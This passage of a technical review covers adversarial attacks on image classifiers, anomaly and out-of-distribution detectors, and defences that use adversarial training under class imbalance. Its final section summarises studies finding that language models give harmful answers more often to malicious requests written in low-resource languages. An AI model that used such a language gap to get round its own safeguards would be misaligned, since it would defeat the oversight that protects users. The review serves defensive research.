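Lee, Fang and Chang add a check on the classifier's answers. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to drift over time. For camera frames, they expect that probability to fluctuate without a trend. Their system collects similar queries and applies a standard statistical test for correlation over time. They tried it on sequences of 50 queries from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they used 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, which consisted of random images, noisy copies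 of one image, and camera stills.

| | Attacks caught | Harmless sequences flagged, CIFAR-10 | Harmless sequences flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100% on both | 66% | 63% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 53% and 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity and drift | 100% on both | 0% | 0% |

In a test that mixed attack queries into a longer stream, the new system detected attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, long before an attack would normally succeed. On ImageNet, 94% of the queries it flagged belonged to an attack, compared with 58% for Blacklight with default settings. Precision would be lower on a service with fewer attacks.

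The evidence on adaptive attackers is thinner. Lee, Fang and Chang tried one adaptive method, OARS, against the similarity check alone, with 20 images from each data set. OARS never succeeded within 50,000 queries, whereas on ImageNet it beat Blacklight for 35% or 55% of the images, depending on the underlying attack. No successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The group also got past Blacklight with a small change to an existing attack, so the new system's record against a single method is weak evidence that it would resist others.

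Monitoring queries also doesn't help against attackers who have the model's parameters or can train a good enough substitute. They can prepare the image privately and submit it once.

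## Can an attacker fool the anomaly detector itself?

An attacker can start from a real anomaly, such as a photograph of a cracked machine part, and alter it until the detector classifies it as normal. This usually works against an unprotected detector. Changes that people can hardly see can make a nearly perfect detector score anomalies as less anomalous than ordinary inputs. Defences prevent some of the damage, but some of their best results were measured against attacks that didn't target the detector.

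### Missed anomalies and false alarms

Let $A(x)$ be the anomaly score. An attacker who wants to hide an outlier $z$ looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that makes $A(z+\delta)$ as low as possible. For example, a supplier could try to get defective parts through an automated inspection. An attacker can also trigger false alarms by changing an ordinary input $x$ to make $A(x+\delta)$ as high as possible. Someone could nudge healthy patients' readings until hospital staff stop reacting to the monitor. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) cites hospital research that links false alarms with slower responses to later genuine alarms.

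In both attacks, the attacker only has to change one number, the score. This is easier than the task in the last section, where the attacker had to fool a classifier and a detector at once.

### Why detectors are exposed

Most anomaly scores are smooth functions of the input, so the search used against classifiers works on them too. Each pixel has a tiny effect, but the effects add up. Suppose that changing one number in an image from 0 to 1 would move the score by 0.02 standard deviations. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, each in the helpful direction, moves it by

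$$3072\times\frac{8}{255}\times 0.02\approx 1.9$$

standard deviations. If the scores of ordinary inputs and outliers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres $g$ apart, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. A gap of 3 gives an AUROC of 98.3%. Lowering the outliers' scores by 2 reduces it to 76%, and raising the ordinary inputs' scores by 2 as well reduces it to 24%. The defender can't fix this by reversing the alarm, because unaltered inputs would then come out in the wrong order.

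Training also does little to control the detector's scores around outliers, since the outliers that appear in use may be unlike anything in the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved how badly a classifier's confidence can behave there. A ReLU network is built from units that replace negative values with zero. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. If one multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$, the result eventually stays in one region, where

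$$s_c(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_c\cdot x)+a_c$$

for some fixed $v_c$ and $a_c$. Unless two classes share the same $v_c$, the leading class's advantage almost always grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and its probability approaches 100%. With two classes and a lead of $0.1\alpha$, confidence is 73% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=100$.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. Hein and colleagues also proved that another type of network, which scores inputs by their distance from training examples, avoids the behaviour by giving all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. For ordinary networks, they proposed searching around noise images for the points of highest confidence and training the network to give low-confidence predictions there.

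### Damage to image detectors

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors for CIFAR-10 on eight sets of outliers. The attack targeted each detector's score directly, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows AUROC.

| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
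| Mahalanobis distance, large pretrained network | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| ATOM, a defence | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, a defence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD, the group's own defence | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The last column is a harsh test because altering both groups in effect doubles the attacker's budget. An attacker trying to get an outlier past the detector rarely controls everyone else's inputs too, so the fourth column is more relevant to this attack. There, every detector except ATD performs close to chance.

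Earlier defences had looked better because their developers tested them too leniently. Some allowed changes of only 1/255, and others attacked the classifier instead of the detector. A defence called OSAD, for example, had an AUROC of 81.3% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered ordinary images to fool its classifier, but 54.4% when they altered the images to fool its detector.

Older scores without a defence also did badly in a more recent test. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked outliers with perturbations of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 3.8% for softmax confidence and 3.2% for the energy score.

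### Inspecting manufactured parts

Industrial inspection usually starts with photographs of defect-free products and no examples of defects. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studied a detector that needs only a handful of such photographs. A large pretrained network, DINOv2, converts each photograph into features for 1,024 small patches. For every patch of a new image, the detector measures the distance to the nearest stored patch, then averages the largest 1% of these distances.

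This score isn't smooth, because the nearest stored patch can switch abruptly as the image changes, but that gave the detector little protection. The researchers trained a small network to predict the distances, computed the attack on that network, and used the altered images against the real detector.

They also built a two-part defence. The first part shifts the image by a few pixels in several directions and takes the median result, since an attack tuned to one division of the image into patches works less well when that division shifts. The second is a small network that moves altered features back towards clean ones. An adaptive attack then took both parts into account. The table shows AUROC for whole images on three collections of product photographs, with four stored photographs per product and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

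| | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 97.5% | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 24.9% | 32.1% |
| Defence, no attack | 97.7% | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| Defence, standard attack | 76.2% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| Defence, adaptive attack | 67.1% | 62.5% | 55.4% |

The defence lowers ordinary detection performance by at most 2.4 points and stops the attack from reversing the ranking. But an inspection system with an AUROC of 67% would be of little use. On VisA, the standard attack reduced performance slightly more than the adaptive one, so the adaptive figures are not a lower bound on performance under attack.

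PatchGuard, a detector that relies on adversarial training with the full set of photographs of defect-free items, had an AUROC of 68.3% on MVTec-AD, 75.8% on VisA and 70.6% on MPDD under the standard attack. Khan and Krawczyk report a higher score on MVTec-AD under the same attack, but their lead disappears once the attacker adapts to their defence. Without an attack, PatchGuard's AUROC on MVTec-AD was 92.7%, five points lower than theirs.

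### Adversarial training on outliers

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust to small changes in its training images, but not to small changes in outliers. ATD therefore trains on attacked versions of both ordinary images and real outliers. It extracts features with a network that has already undergone adversarial training, and a second network learns to separate the features of ordinary images from those of outliers. The outlier features come from real photographs of food and from a generator trained to imitate the features of ordinary images. ATD does not attack the generated features.

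Without an attack, ATD's AUROC is only about three points below that of OpenGAN, the undefended method it builds on. Most of the protection comes from the feature network. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with one trained in the ordinary way, AUROC under attacks that altered both groups fell from 69.3% to 2.9%.

The paper's two-dimensional example shows why it is difficult to protect both ordinary data and outliers. A wide margin around the ordinary data prevents false alarms but lets more outliers pass as ordinary. A tight margin has the opposite effect. ATD also did worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 55.3% when both groups were altered.

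### Sharpness-aware training

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to avoid the need for sample outliers. They argue that adversarial training makes the loss change abruptly as the parameters change, which spoils the features that a detector relies on. Their method, SaGD, combines adversarial training with a search for parameters whose close neighbours also do well:

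$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}\;L(\theta+u)$$

Here $u$ is a small change to the parameters rather than to the image, and $\rho$ is its maximum size. The anomaly score is the distance to a near neighbour among the training images.

On CIFAR-10, SaGD had an AUROC of 95.8% without an attack and 94.7% under projected gradient descent at 8/255. The same design without either kind of training had 96.1% and 72.0%, so the defence seems to lower AUROC only slightly when there is no attack.

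That is probably too good to be true. The attacks came from a software toolbox for fooling classifiers, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as targeting SaGD's distance score. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose under attack, from 87.3% to 88.1%. A competent attack on the score could not raise AUROC, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. ATD also scored higher in these tests than in its developers' own, at 79.6% against 69.3%. The results show that SaGD copes well with images altered to fool a classifier, but its resistance to an attack on the detector has not been measured.

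The sharpness-aware part also contributed little to AUROC. Removing it lowered the average AUROC over clean images and five attacks from 94.8% to 94.5%, while removing adversarial training lowered it to 80.4%.

### Smoothing the score

ROSS, a method from Stoica and colleagues, leaves the trained network unchanged. It makes 25 copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the median of their anomaly scores. An attacker then has to shift the scores of about half the copies instead of a single score.

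ROSS also uses the spread of the 25 scores, because outliers tend to have less stable scores. A high score means an ordinary input. If the median passes a threshold that 95% of ordinary images reach, ROSS multiplies the excess by $1+0.05/v$, where $v$ is the typical deviation from the median. The multiplier is 1.5 when $v$ is 0.1 and 6 when $v$ is 0.01, so an input with steadier scores is rated more ordinary.

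The amount of noise sets the balance between ordinary detection and protection against attacks. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 with attacks at 8/255. Noise is given as a standard deviation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Noise | No attack | Ordinary images altered | Outliers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
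| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

No noise level in the table is satisfactory. With little noise, the detector works but stops working when attacked, and with a lot of noise, it barely works at all. The tradeoff is better against weaker attacks. At an attack strength of 2/255, a noise level of 0.05 kept AUROC at 79% or more in both directions.

Testing both directions of attack is important because a detector can do much worse against one than the other. PRO, an earlier method, nudges each input towards lower confidence before scoring it. With perturbations of up to 8/255, its AUROC was 56.0% when the attacker altered ordinary images, but 10.5% when the attacker disguised outliers as ordinary images. ROSS protects about equally against both attacks.

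The main attacks targeted the score before smoothing. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the smoothed score. Those attacks did less damage, but they were tested only at a perturbation size of 4/255 and with five noisy copies.

### Certified bounds

When an attack on a detector fails, the attack may simply have been too weak. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes a cause of such failures that is specific to outliers. An outlier can make a whole layer of a ReLU network output zero, so small changes to the input don't affect the network's output and the attacker's search has no gradient to follow. The detector then looks robust when it isn't. Restarting the search from other points and using attacks computed on other models exposed weaknesses that a simple attack had missed.

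Certified methods avoid the problem by calculating a limit that no attack within the budget can pass. They aim to bound the worst-case AUROC,

$$P\Big(\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}A(z+\delta)\;>\;A(x)\Big)$$

for a random ordinary input $x$ and a random outlier $z$. An actual attack gives a figure at or above this value, because a better attack might exist, while a certificate gives a figure at or below it. The true value lies between the two.

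One way to get a certificate is to follow ranges of values through the network. If two inputs each lie within 0.1 of 0.5, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this for every unit in every layer gives a guaranteed maximum for the classifier's confidence. The ranges widen as they pass through the layers, so this maximum can be far above any confidence an attacker could produce.

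*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses random noise instead, and provides a bound for any classifier without retraining it. The standard bound of this type says that if a classifier's average confidence over noisy copies of an outlier is $q$, a total change of size $r$ can raise it to at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

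where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $q=30\%$ and $\sigma=0.25$, a total change of 0.25 can raise confidence to 68% at most. But a budget of 8/255 per number allows a total change of about 1.7 in a CIFAR-10 image, and for that the formula gives a limit of practically 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

Certified robustness can reduce a detector's ordinary performance, by an amount that varies between methods. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents a method with, as its title suggests, almost no such loss. Its guarantee covers attacks that disguise outliers as normal data, but not attacks that make normal data trigger false alarms.

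The guarantee is also an average over random outliers. The same paper considers a stricter measure, in which the attacker chooses both the outlier and the change to it, but does not use it because a single outlier with high confidence would bring that measure close to zero. Averaging is reasonable for comparing methods, but it leaves a serious gap for security because an attacker needs only one outlier that works.

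### Selective training for medical sensors

ROAST, a method by Elnawawy and colleagues, protects models that predict blood glucose, sepsis or death from patients' readings. An attacker can raise the glucose readings so that the system recommends insulin the patient doesn't need. These attacks are hardest to detect in patients whose glucose is often high. A detector trained on every patient's readings learns a very wide normal range, so it can miss altered readings that fall within it.

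ROAST simulates an attack on each patient, selects the group that the attack affects less, and trains the detector on that group's readings plus altered versions of them. In the glucose data, this group was 3 of 12 patients. When the attacker had limited knowledge of the prediction model, recall averaged over three detectors and three data sets was 16.2% higher than with training on everyone's unaltered readings. With full knowledge and a single-step attack, the gain was 3.93%. Recall also rose for the patients left out of training, from 65% to 71% on average over a wider set of attacks and detectors.

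Most detectors kept their precision, but the nearest-neighbour detector's fell from 60% to 39% under the single-step attack. The researchers set most of the detectors to treat half of their training examples as anomalous. Where attacks are rare, false alarms at such a threshold would far outnumber real attacks.

The attacker in these experiments doesn't know a detector exists. ROAST improves the detection of ordinary attacks on the prediction model, but nobody has yet tested it against an attacker who also tries to keep the anomaly score low. Elnawawy and colleagues expect that such an attacker could reduce its recall.

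### Long-tailed data, outliers and attacks together

No published experiment seems to combine a long-tailed training set, outliers and an attack on the detector. Searches of the preprint literature found only studies that cover part of this combination. Wang et al. and Udayangani et al. studied outliers with long-tailed training data but without an attacker. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) attacks classifiers trained on long-tailed data, without outliers, and describes the combination of attacks and long-tailed data as far less studied than long-tailed classification alone.

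The closest evidence concerns scarce data rather than unbalanced classes. Khan and Krawczyk varied the number of normal photographs stored per product and found that a shortage hurt the defended detector much more under attack. On MVTec-AD, going from one photograph to eight raised its AUROC by only 1.8 points without an attack, from 96.4% to 98.2%, but by 17.5 points under the standard attack, from 65.1% to 82.6%. The undefended detector showed no such trend, so the extra photographs probably helped by giving the defence more to learn from.

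Tail classes will probably also suffer more from an attack, because their scores are closer to those of outliers. For outlier exposure on CIFAR-10-LT, Miao and colleagues reported AUROCs of 96.0% for head classes and 82.6% for tail classes. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, these correspond to gaps of about 2.5 and 1.3 standard deviations between the average inlier and outlier scores. An attack that lowers every outlier's score by one standard deviation would reduce AUROC by 11 points for head classes, to 85%, and by 23 points for tail classes, to 59%.

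This is conjecture, because the calculation assumes that an attack shifts all scores equally, and a network's scores may change more or less sharply around classes it has rarely seen. Settling the question would require training on two datasets of the same size, one balanced and one long-tailed, attacking the detector's score in each case, and reporting results separately for head and tail classes.

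## Does class imbalance make a system easier to attack?

Class imbalance makes rare classes easier to attack and common classes harder. This is a problem for most security uses, because the attacker usually wants something rare, such as a fraudulent payment, to pass as something common. Rare classes are vulnerable for the same reasons they are prone to ordinary errors. The decision boundary sits too close to them, and they have too few examples. Both problems matter more under attack, and adversarial training can push the boundary even closer to the rare class.

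### A shifted boundary under attack

In the two-curve example with $K = 100$, the boundary that minimises errors is at −2.30, well inside the rare class. Suppose an attacker can move any input by 0.5 towards the wrong side. The top and bottom rows of the table compare this boundary with a balanced one at 0.

| Boundary | Rare, no attack | Rare, attacked | Common, no attack | Common, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
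| Ordinary training, −2.30 | 10% | 4% | 99.95% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training, −4.61 | 0.02% | 0.002% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Balanced, 0 | 84% | 69% | 84% | 69% |

With the boundary at −2.30, the classifier gets 90% of rare inputs wrong even without an attack. The attack therefore lowers accuracy on the rare class by only 6 percentage points, compared with 15 points for each class with a balanced boundary. But it overturns 63% of the correct answers on the rare class, compared with 18% for the balanced boundary and 0.2% for the common class.

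The middle row shows what happens if the defender trains against the attack. During adversarial training, the attacker moves each common input left by $\varepsilon$ and each rare input right by $\varepsilon$, so the centres of the two curves become $1-\varepsilon$ and $-(1-\varepsilon)$. The curves overlap more, each input carries less evidence, and the class sizes count for more. The boundary with the fewest errors under attack is at

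$$x = -\frac{\log K}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the boundary is twice as far from the middle as before, the same shift that squaring $K$ would cause. The defender has minimised the average error under attack by giving up on the rare class almost completely. Logit adjustment still works, because cancelling the $\log K$ term puts the boundary back at 0 for any $\varepsilon$.

This example leaves out that a real network can also learn better features from adversarial training. Still, *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* also concludes, from its own theoretical analysis, that adversarial training harms tail classes more than ordinary training does. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) saw the effect in image classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and on long-tailed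 data most of that loss was in the tail classes.

### Robustness needs more examples

Moving the boundary cannot make up for a lack of examples, and a classifier can need many more examples to learn to resist an attack than to learn to classify unaltered inputs. Suppose each input has 10,000 measurements, each with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 5. A simple classifier reverses the signs of the training examples from the −1 class, then uses the average of all $n$ training examples as its weights. The attacker may change every measurement by 0.5, half the distance from either class mean to the midpoint between them.

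| Training examples | Correct, no attack | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | about 8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | about 56% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

After training on a single example, the noise in each weight is five times as large as the signal. This has little effect on ordinary inputs, because their own noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights and mostly averages out over 10,000 measurements. But an attacker who knows the weights can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so that the effects of the noise add up. Training on more examples makes the weights less noisy, which removes this advantage.

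Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved a general version in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In a model of this kind with $d$ measurements, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness to a fixed change in each measurement requires a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the learning method. The square root is about 55 for a CIFAR image and 388 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. These figures give only the rate of growth, because the theorem has unknown constants and real images don't follow bell curves. In a second model, where each measurement takes only two values, a suitable non-linear classifier doesn't need the extra examples.

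If images behave more like the first model, a tail class with enough examples for ordinary recognition may still have far too few for robustness.

### RoBal and gains that were not real

Experiments on this question have to start from a defended network, because an undefended one has no robustness that could differ between classes. On CIFAR-10-LT with a $K$ of 50, Wu and colleagues' ordinarily trained network classified 77.2% of unaltered images correctly, but none under projected gradient descent at 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 29.3% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 62.3%.

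They then combined adversarial training with many corrections for imbalance. They measured robustness with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and with AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks and has no settings to tune. The table gives accuracy for adversarial training with a few of these corrections.

| | No attack | Gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 62.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
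| with resampling | 58.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| with reweighting | 64.3% | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| with class weights rescaled afterwards | 73.8% | 39.1% | 28.2% |
| with balanced softmax | 74.5% | 32.5% | 30.6% |

Rescaling the last layer's weights according to class size appears to add ten points of robustness, but the gain disappears under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues call such gains fake and attribute them to the size of the logits. Dividing every logit by 10 doesn't change the order of the classes, so it cannot make a network more robust, but it does misdirect the attack, which weights each wrong class by its softmax probability. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the wrong classes have logits of 3 and 0, the first wrong class gets 20 times the weight of the second, and the attack moves toward the nearest boundary. After the logits are divided by 10, the ratio is only 1.35, so the attack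 moves toward a mixture of the two. Very large logits also weaken the attack, because the correct class then has a probability of almost 1 and the gradient practically vanishes.

It is much easier to get a model to recognise tail images than to keep it recognising them under attack. Several corrections raised accuracy on unaltered images by ten points or more, but none in the table raised accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 2.4 points.

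Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, scales features and class weights to a fixed length, adds margins that depend on class size, and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and altered images. Its accuracy was 32.0% under AutoAttack and 74.5% without an attack.

### What was doing the work

Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, found that part of RoBal's apparent robustness had the same cause as the gains that Wu and colleagues had exposed. When they multiplied RoBal's logits by 10 while computing the gradient descent attack, robust accuracy on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, fell from 38.5% to 33.5%.

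They also looked at the altered images that adversarial training generates. On balanced CIFAR-10, the network's wrong answers for these images were spread evenly over the classes. On the long-tailed version, the network labelled most of the altered images as head classes, regardless of their true class, so few attacks in training ended in a tail class. Their method, REAT, counts how many attacks ended in each class during the previous pass through the data and reweights the attack's objective to spread them more evenly. It also pushes the features of tail classes away from those of other classes.

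REAT had a robust accuracy of 32.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 31.1% for RoBal. Plain adversarial training with balanced softmax reached 31.2% in the same tests, so REAT's additions to balanced softmax improved robust accuracy by about one percentage point.

Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, took RoBal apart to see which components mattered:

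| | No attack | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.9% | 26.8% | 21 |
| with balanced softmax | 70.2% | 29.5% | 21 |
| Full RoBal | 70.3% | 29.5% | 39 |

Balanced softmax accounts for nearly all of the improvement and adds almost no computation. They also found that RoBal's published code cut the learning rate much faster than the paper described, to about $10^{-26}$ by the end, which effectively stopped training early. With the paper's schedule, robust accuracy on new images fell late in training. This is robust overfitting, in which a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting them on other images.

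Yue and colleagues' most informative result concerns data augmentation, which alters the training images, for example by rotating or recolouring them. On long-tailed data, augmentation both limited robust overfitting and raised the best robustness a network reached. Earlier studies on balanced data had found only the first effect. RandAugment, which draws at random on 14 kinds of alteration, raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 34.2%. The difference was larger at the end of training, when accuracy was 33.4% with RandAugment and 27.0% without it. Of the 14 kinds, only changes of contrast helped when used alone, and robustness rose with the number of kinds available. They conclude that augmentation helps by making the examples more varied. This fits the view that a scarcity of examples causes much of the remaining weakness, since balanced softmax had already corrected the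 decision boundary.

### Finding the weak classes by their errors

Balanced softmax favours classes with few images. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses each class's average loss instead, so a class with plenty of images can also get help if the network does badly on it. It trains the network in the ordinary way for 40 passes through the data, then switches to adversarial training with a loss that has three parts: an average in which every class counts equally, a penalty for classes whose loss is far from that average, and a term that grows when a few classes hold most of the loss.

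They also propose reporting "balanced robustness", the average of each class's robust accuracy, so that good results on common classes in a long-tailed test set cannot hide failures on rare ones.

At a $K$ of 10, a model given ordinary adversarial training correctly classified 54% of trucks, the rarest class, without an attack and 10% under a gradient descent attack. Balanced softmax raised accuracy under attack to 19%, and TAET raised it to 27%. The truck percentages are all whole numbers, which is consistent with a test set of only 100 truck images, so chance could explain TAET's eight-point lead over balanced softmax. TAET was also ahead on frogs, horses and ships, which makes a real improvement more likely.

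TAET's lead over balanced softmax nearly disappeared on 10,015 skin lesion photographs with seven diagnoses and a natural $K$ of about 59. Under AutoAttack, balanced robustness was 21.7% for TAET and 21.0% for balanced softmax, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Without an attack, both scored about 48%. A real long-tailed medical dataset seems to be much harder than CIFAR with images removed.

### Larger perturbations for rarer classes

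RobustLT, the method that Zhang and colleagues present in *Taming the Long Tail*, changes the attack used in training. Images from rare classes get larger perturbations and images from common classes smaller ones. A larger perturbation makes the network defend more space around each rare example, which should push the boundary back towards the common classes. If class $c$ has an imbalance ratio of $K_c$, its budget in training is

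$$\varepsilon_c = \left(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_c}}{\sum_j P(j)\sqrt{\log K_j}}\right)\varepsilon$$

where $P(j)$ is the share of class $j$ in the training set. The sum in the denominator keeps the average budget per image at $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10-LT with a $K$ of 50, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the most frequent class gets 5.6/255 and the rarest 12.9/255. The perturbations also grow gradually from zero over the first 80% of training.

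The $\sqrt{\log K}$ comes from an analysis of two classes with bell-shaped distributions, which calculates the budgets that move the boundary back to the middle. In that analysis, it is only an upper limit on the difference between the two budgets. Zhang and colleagues accept that the exact form isn't universal, and take the general lesson to be that rarer classes should get larger perturbations.

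Attacking the rare class alone during training moves the boundary away from that class only if the classes are far enough apart. In the two-curve example, an attack of size 0.5 moves the best boundary from −2.30 to −2.82, further into the rare class. The curves overlap so much that the best boundary misclassifies more of the rare inputs instead of protecting them. Images have thousands of measurements that help separate the classes, so image classes may well be far enough apart, and the method did help in the experiments.

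The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10-LT with a $K$ of 100. All the results use the same type of network and 20 steps of gradient descent at 8/255. "Tail" means the rarest eight of the ten classes. The last column shows robust accuracy on the tail after adding RobustLT to each row's method.

| | Natural, all | Natural, tail | Robust, all | Robust, tail | Robust, tail, with RobustLT |
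|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.0% | 40.5% | 25.2% | 10.9% | 13.7% |
| REAT | 64.9% | 57.4% | 26.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% |
| RoBal | 69.4% | 63.2% | 29.0% | 18.5% | 26.9% |
| TAET | 57.9% | 51.9% | 27.8% | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| Balanced softmax and augmentation | 75.1% | 70.6% | 34.9% | 26.4% | 32.3% |

RobustLT raises robustness on the tail in every row. Its effect on natural accuracy is mixed: TAET gains 4 points, while balanced softmax with augmentation loses 1.5. On its own, RobustLT helps the tail less than any of the corrections above, so it complements rather than replaces them. RoBal's figures are probably somewhat too high, given how gradient descent behaves on it. Zhang and colleagues also used AutoAttack at $K = 50$, and RobustLT still raised robust accuracy over all classes by 1.3 to 2.9 points for these five methods.

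The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. The balanced softmax row includes data augmentation that the other rows don't, so it is weak evidence about the loss by itself. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on a ResNet at a $K$ of 50, and balanced softmax had a robust accuracy of 22.8% on the tail, behind TAET at 26.1% and RoBal at 26.7%.

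### How much of the gap is due to frequency?

Under ordinary adversarial training, the two most frequent classes, airplanes and cars, have an average robust accuracy of about 82%, compared with 10.9% for the eight tail classes. The 82% is calculated from the table's averages for all ten classes and for the tail.

Class frequency explains only part of that gap. Han Xu and colleagues reported in 2021, in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, that adversarial training on balanced data also protects some classes much better than others. Wu and colleagues found the same with balanced CIFAR-10, where birds, cats and deer had clearly lower robust accuracy than the other classes. On long-tailed data with a $K$ of 50, Yue and colleagues found cats to be the least robust class, even though cats had about 1,360 training images and trucks had 100. Airplanes and cars might have had higher robust accuracy even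 if every class had the same number of images.

One way to remove this confound is to follow the same classes as the imbalance changes. Zhang and colleagues also trained with a $K$ of 10:

| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | $K = 10$ | $K = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes and cars | 78% | 82% |
| The other eight classes | 24% | 11% |

The classes are the same in both columns, so their inherent difficulty cannot explain the change. The training set also shrinks, from about 20,400 images to 12,400, but a general shortage of data should not make airplanes and cars more robust. A shifting boundary would produce both their gain and the tail's loss. This evidence suggests that raising $K$ from 10 to 100 reduces the tail's robustness by more than half, while the large gap that already exists at $K = 10$ has an unknown mixture of causes.

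As a more direct control, Wu and colleagues trained on a balanced set with the same total number of images as the long-tailed one. This lowered accuracy about evenly across all classes, compared with training on the full data set. With the long-tailed set, accuracy fell from the common (head) classes to the rare (tail) classes, and the head classes were more robust than in the networks trained on balanced data. A further test would be to reverse the class order, making trucks common and airplanes rare.

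Zhao and colleagues regard class frequency as only a rough guide to how vulnerable a class is. Their method, CGRm, therefore attacks the network every ten passes during training and records which classes fail and what the network mistakes them for. The network mostly mistakes tail classes for particular head classes. CGRm strengthens training on the classes that fail and adds a margin between each of them and up to three classes it is mistaken for. In one set of tests at a $K$ of 50, balanced softmax gave a robust accuracy of 22.3% on the tail, and the full method gave 27.1%. Removing balanced softmax from the full method lowered the figure to 20.5%, so the method still needs the class counts that balanced softmax uses.

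These figures come from gradient descent attacks. Zhao and colleagues also report results for AutoAttack, which is stronger, but their accuracy for plain adversarial training is higher under AutoAttack (28.9%) than under gradient descent (26.9%), for what should be the same type of network. The two tests must differ in some other way, so their figures shouldn't be combined.

### Languages that are rare in training

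All of these experiments use small images or skin photographs. Language models have a different kind of long tail, because most of their training text is in a few languages but people use them in hundreds. If scarce data weakens defences, safety training should work less well in languages that are rare in the training text.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported early measurements in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in those with a lot. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) also found that models gave harmful answers to malicious requests more often in such languages. Further safety training improved behaviour in the well-supported languages but did little for the others, and the researchers suspected that the original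 training on text was the bottleneck. This resembles the image results, where a late correction cannot supply what the network never learned.

The resemblance is limited, because a request in a rare language is not a small perturbation of an English one, and failing to refuse it is not the same as misclassifying an input. Shen and colleagues also found more irrelevant answers in the rare languages. A model that understands a request poorly may neither refuse it nor give any useful help, so counting missing refusals can overstate the danger. Poor translations can also distort the comparison.

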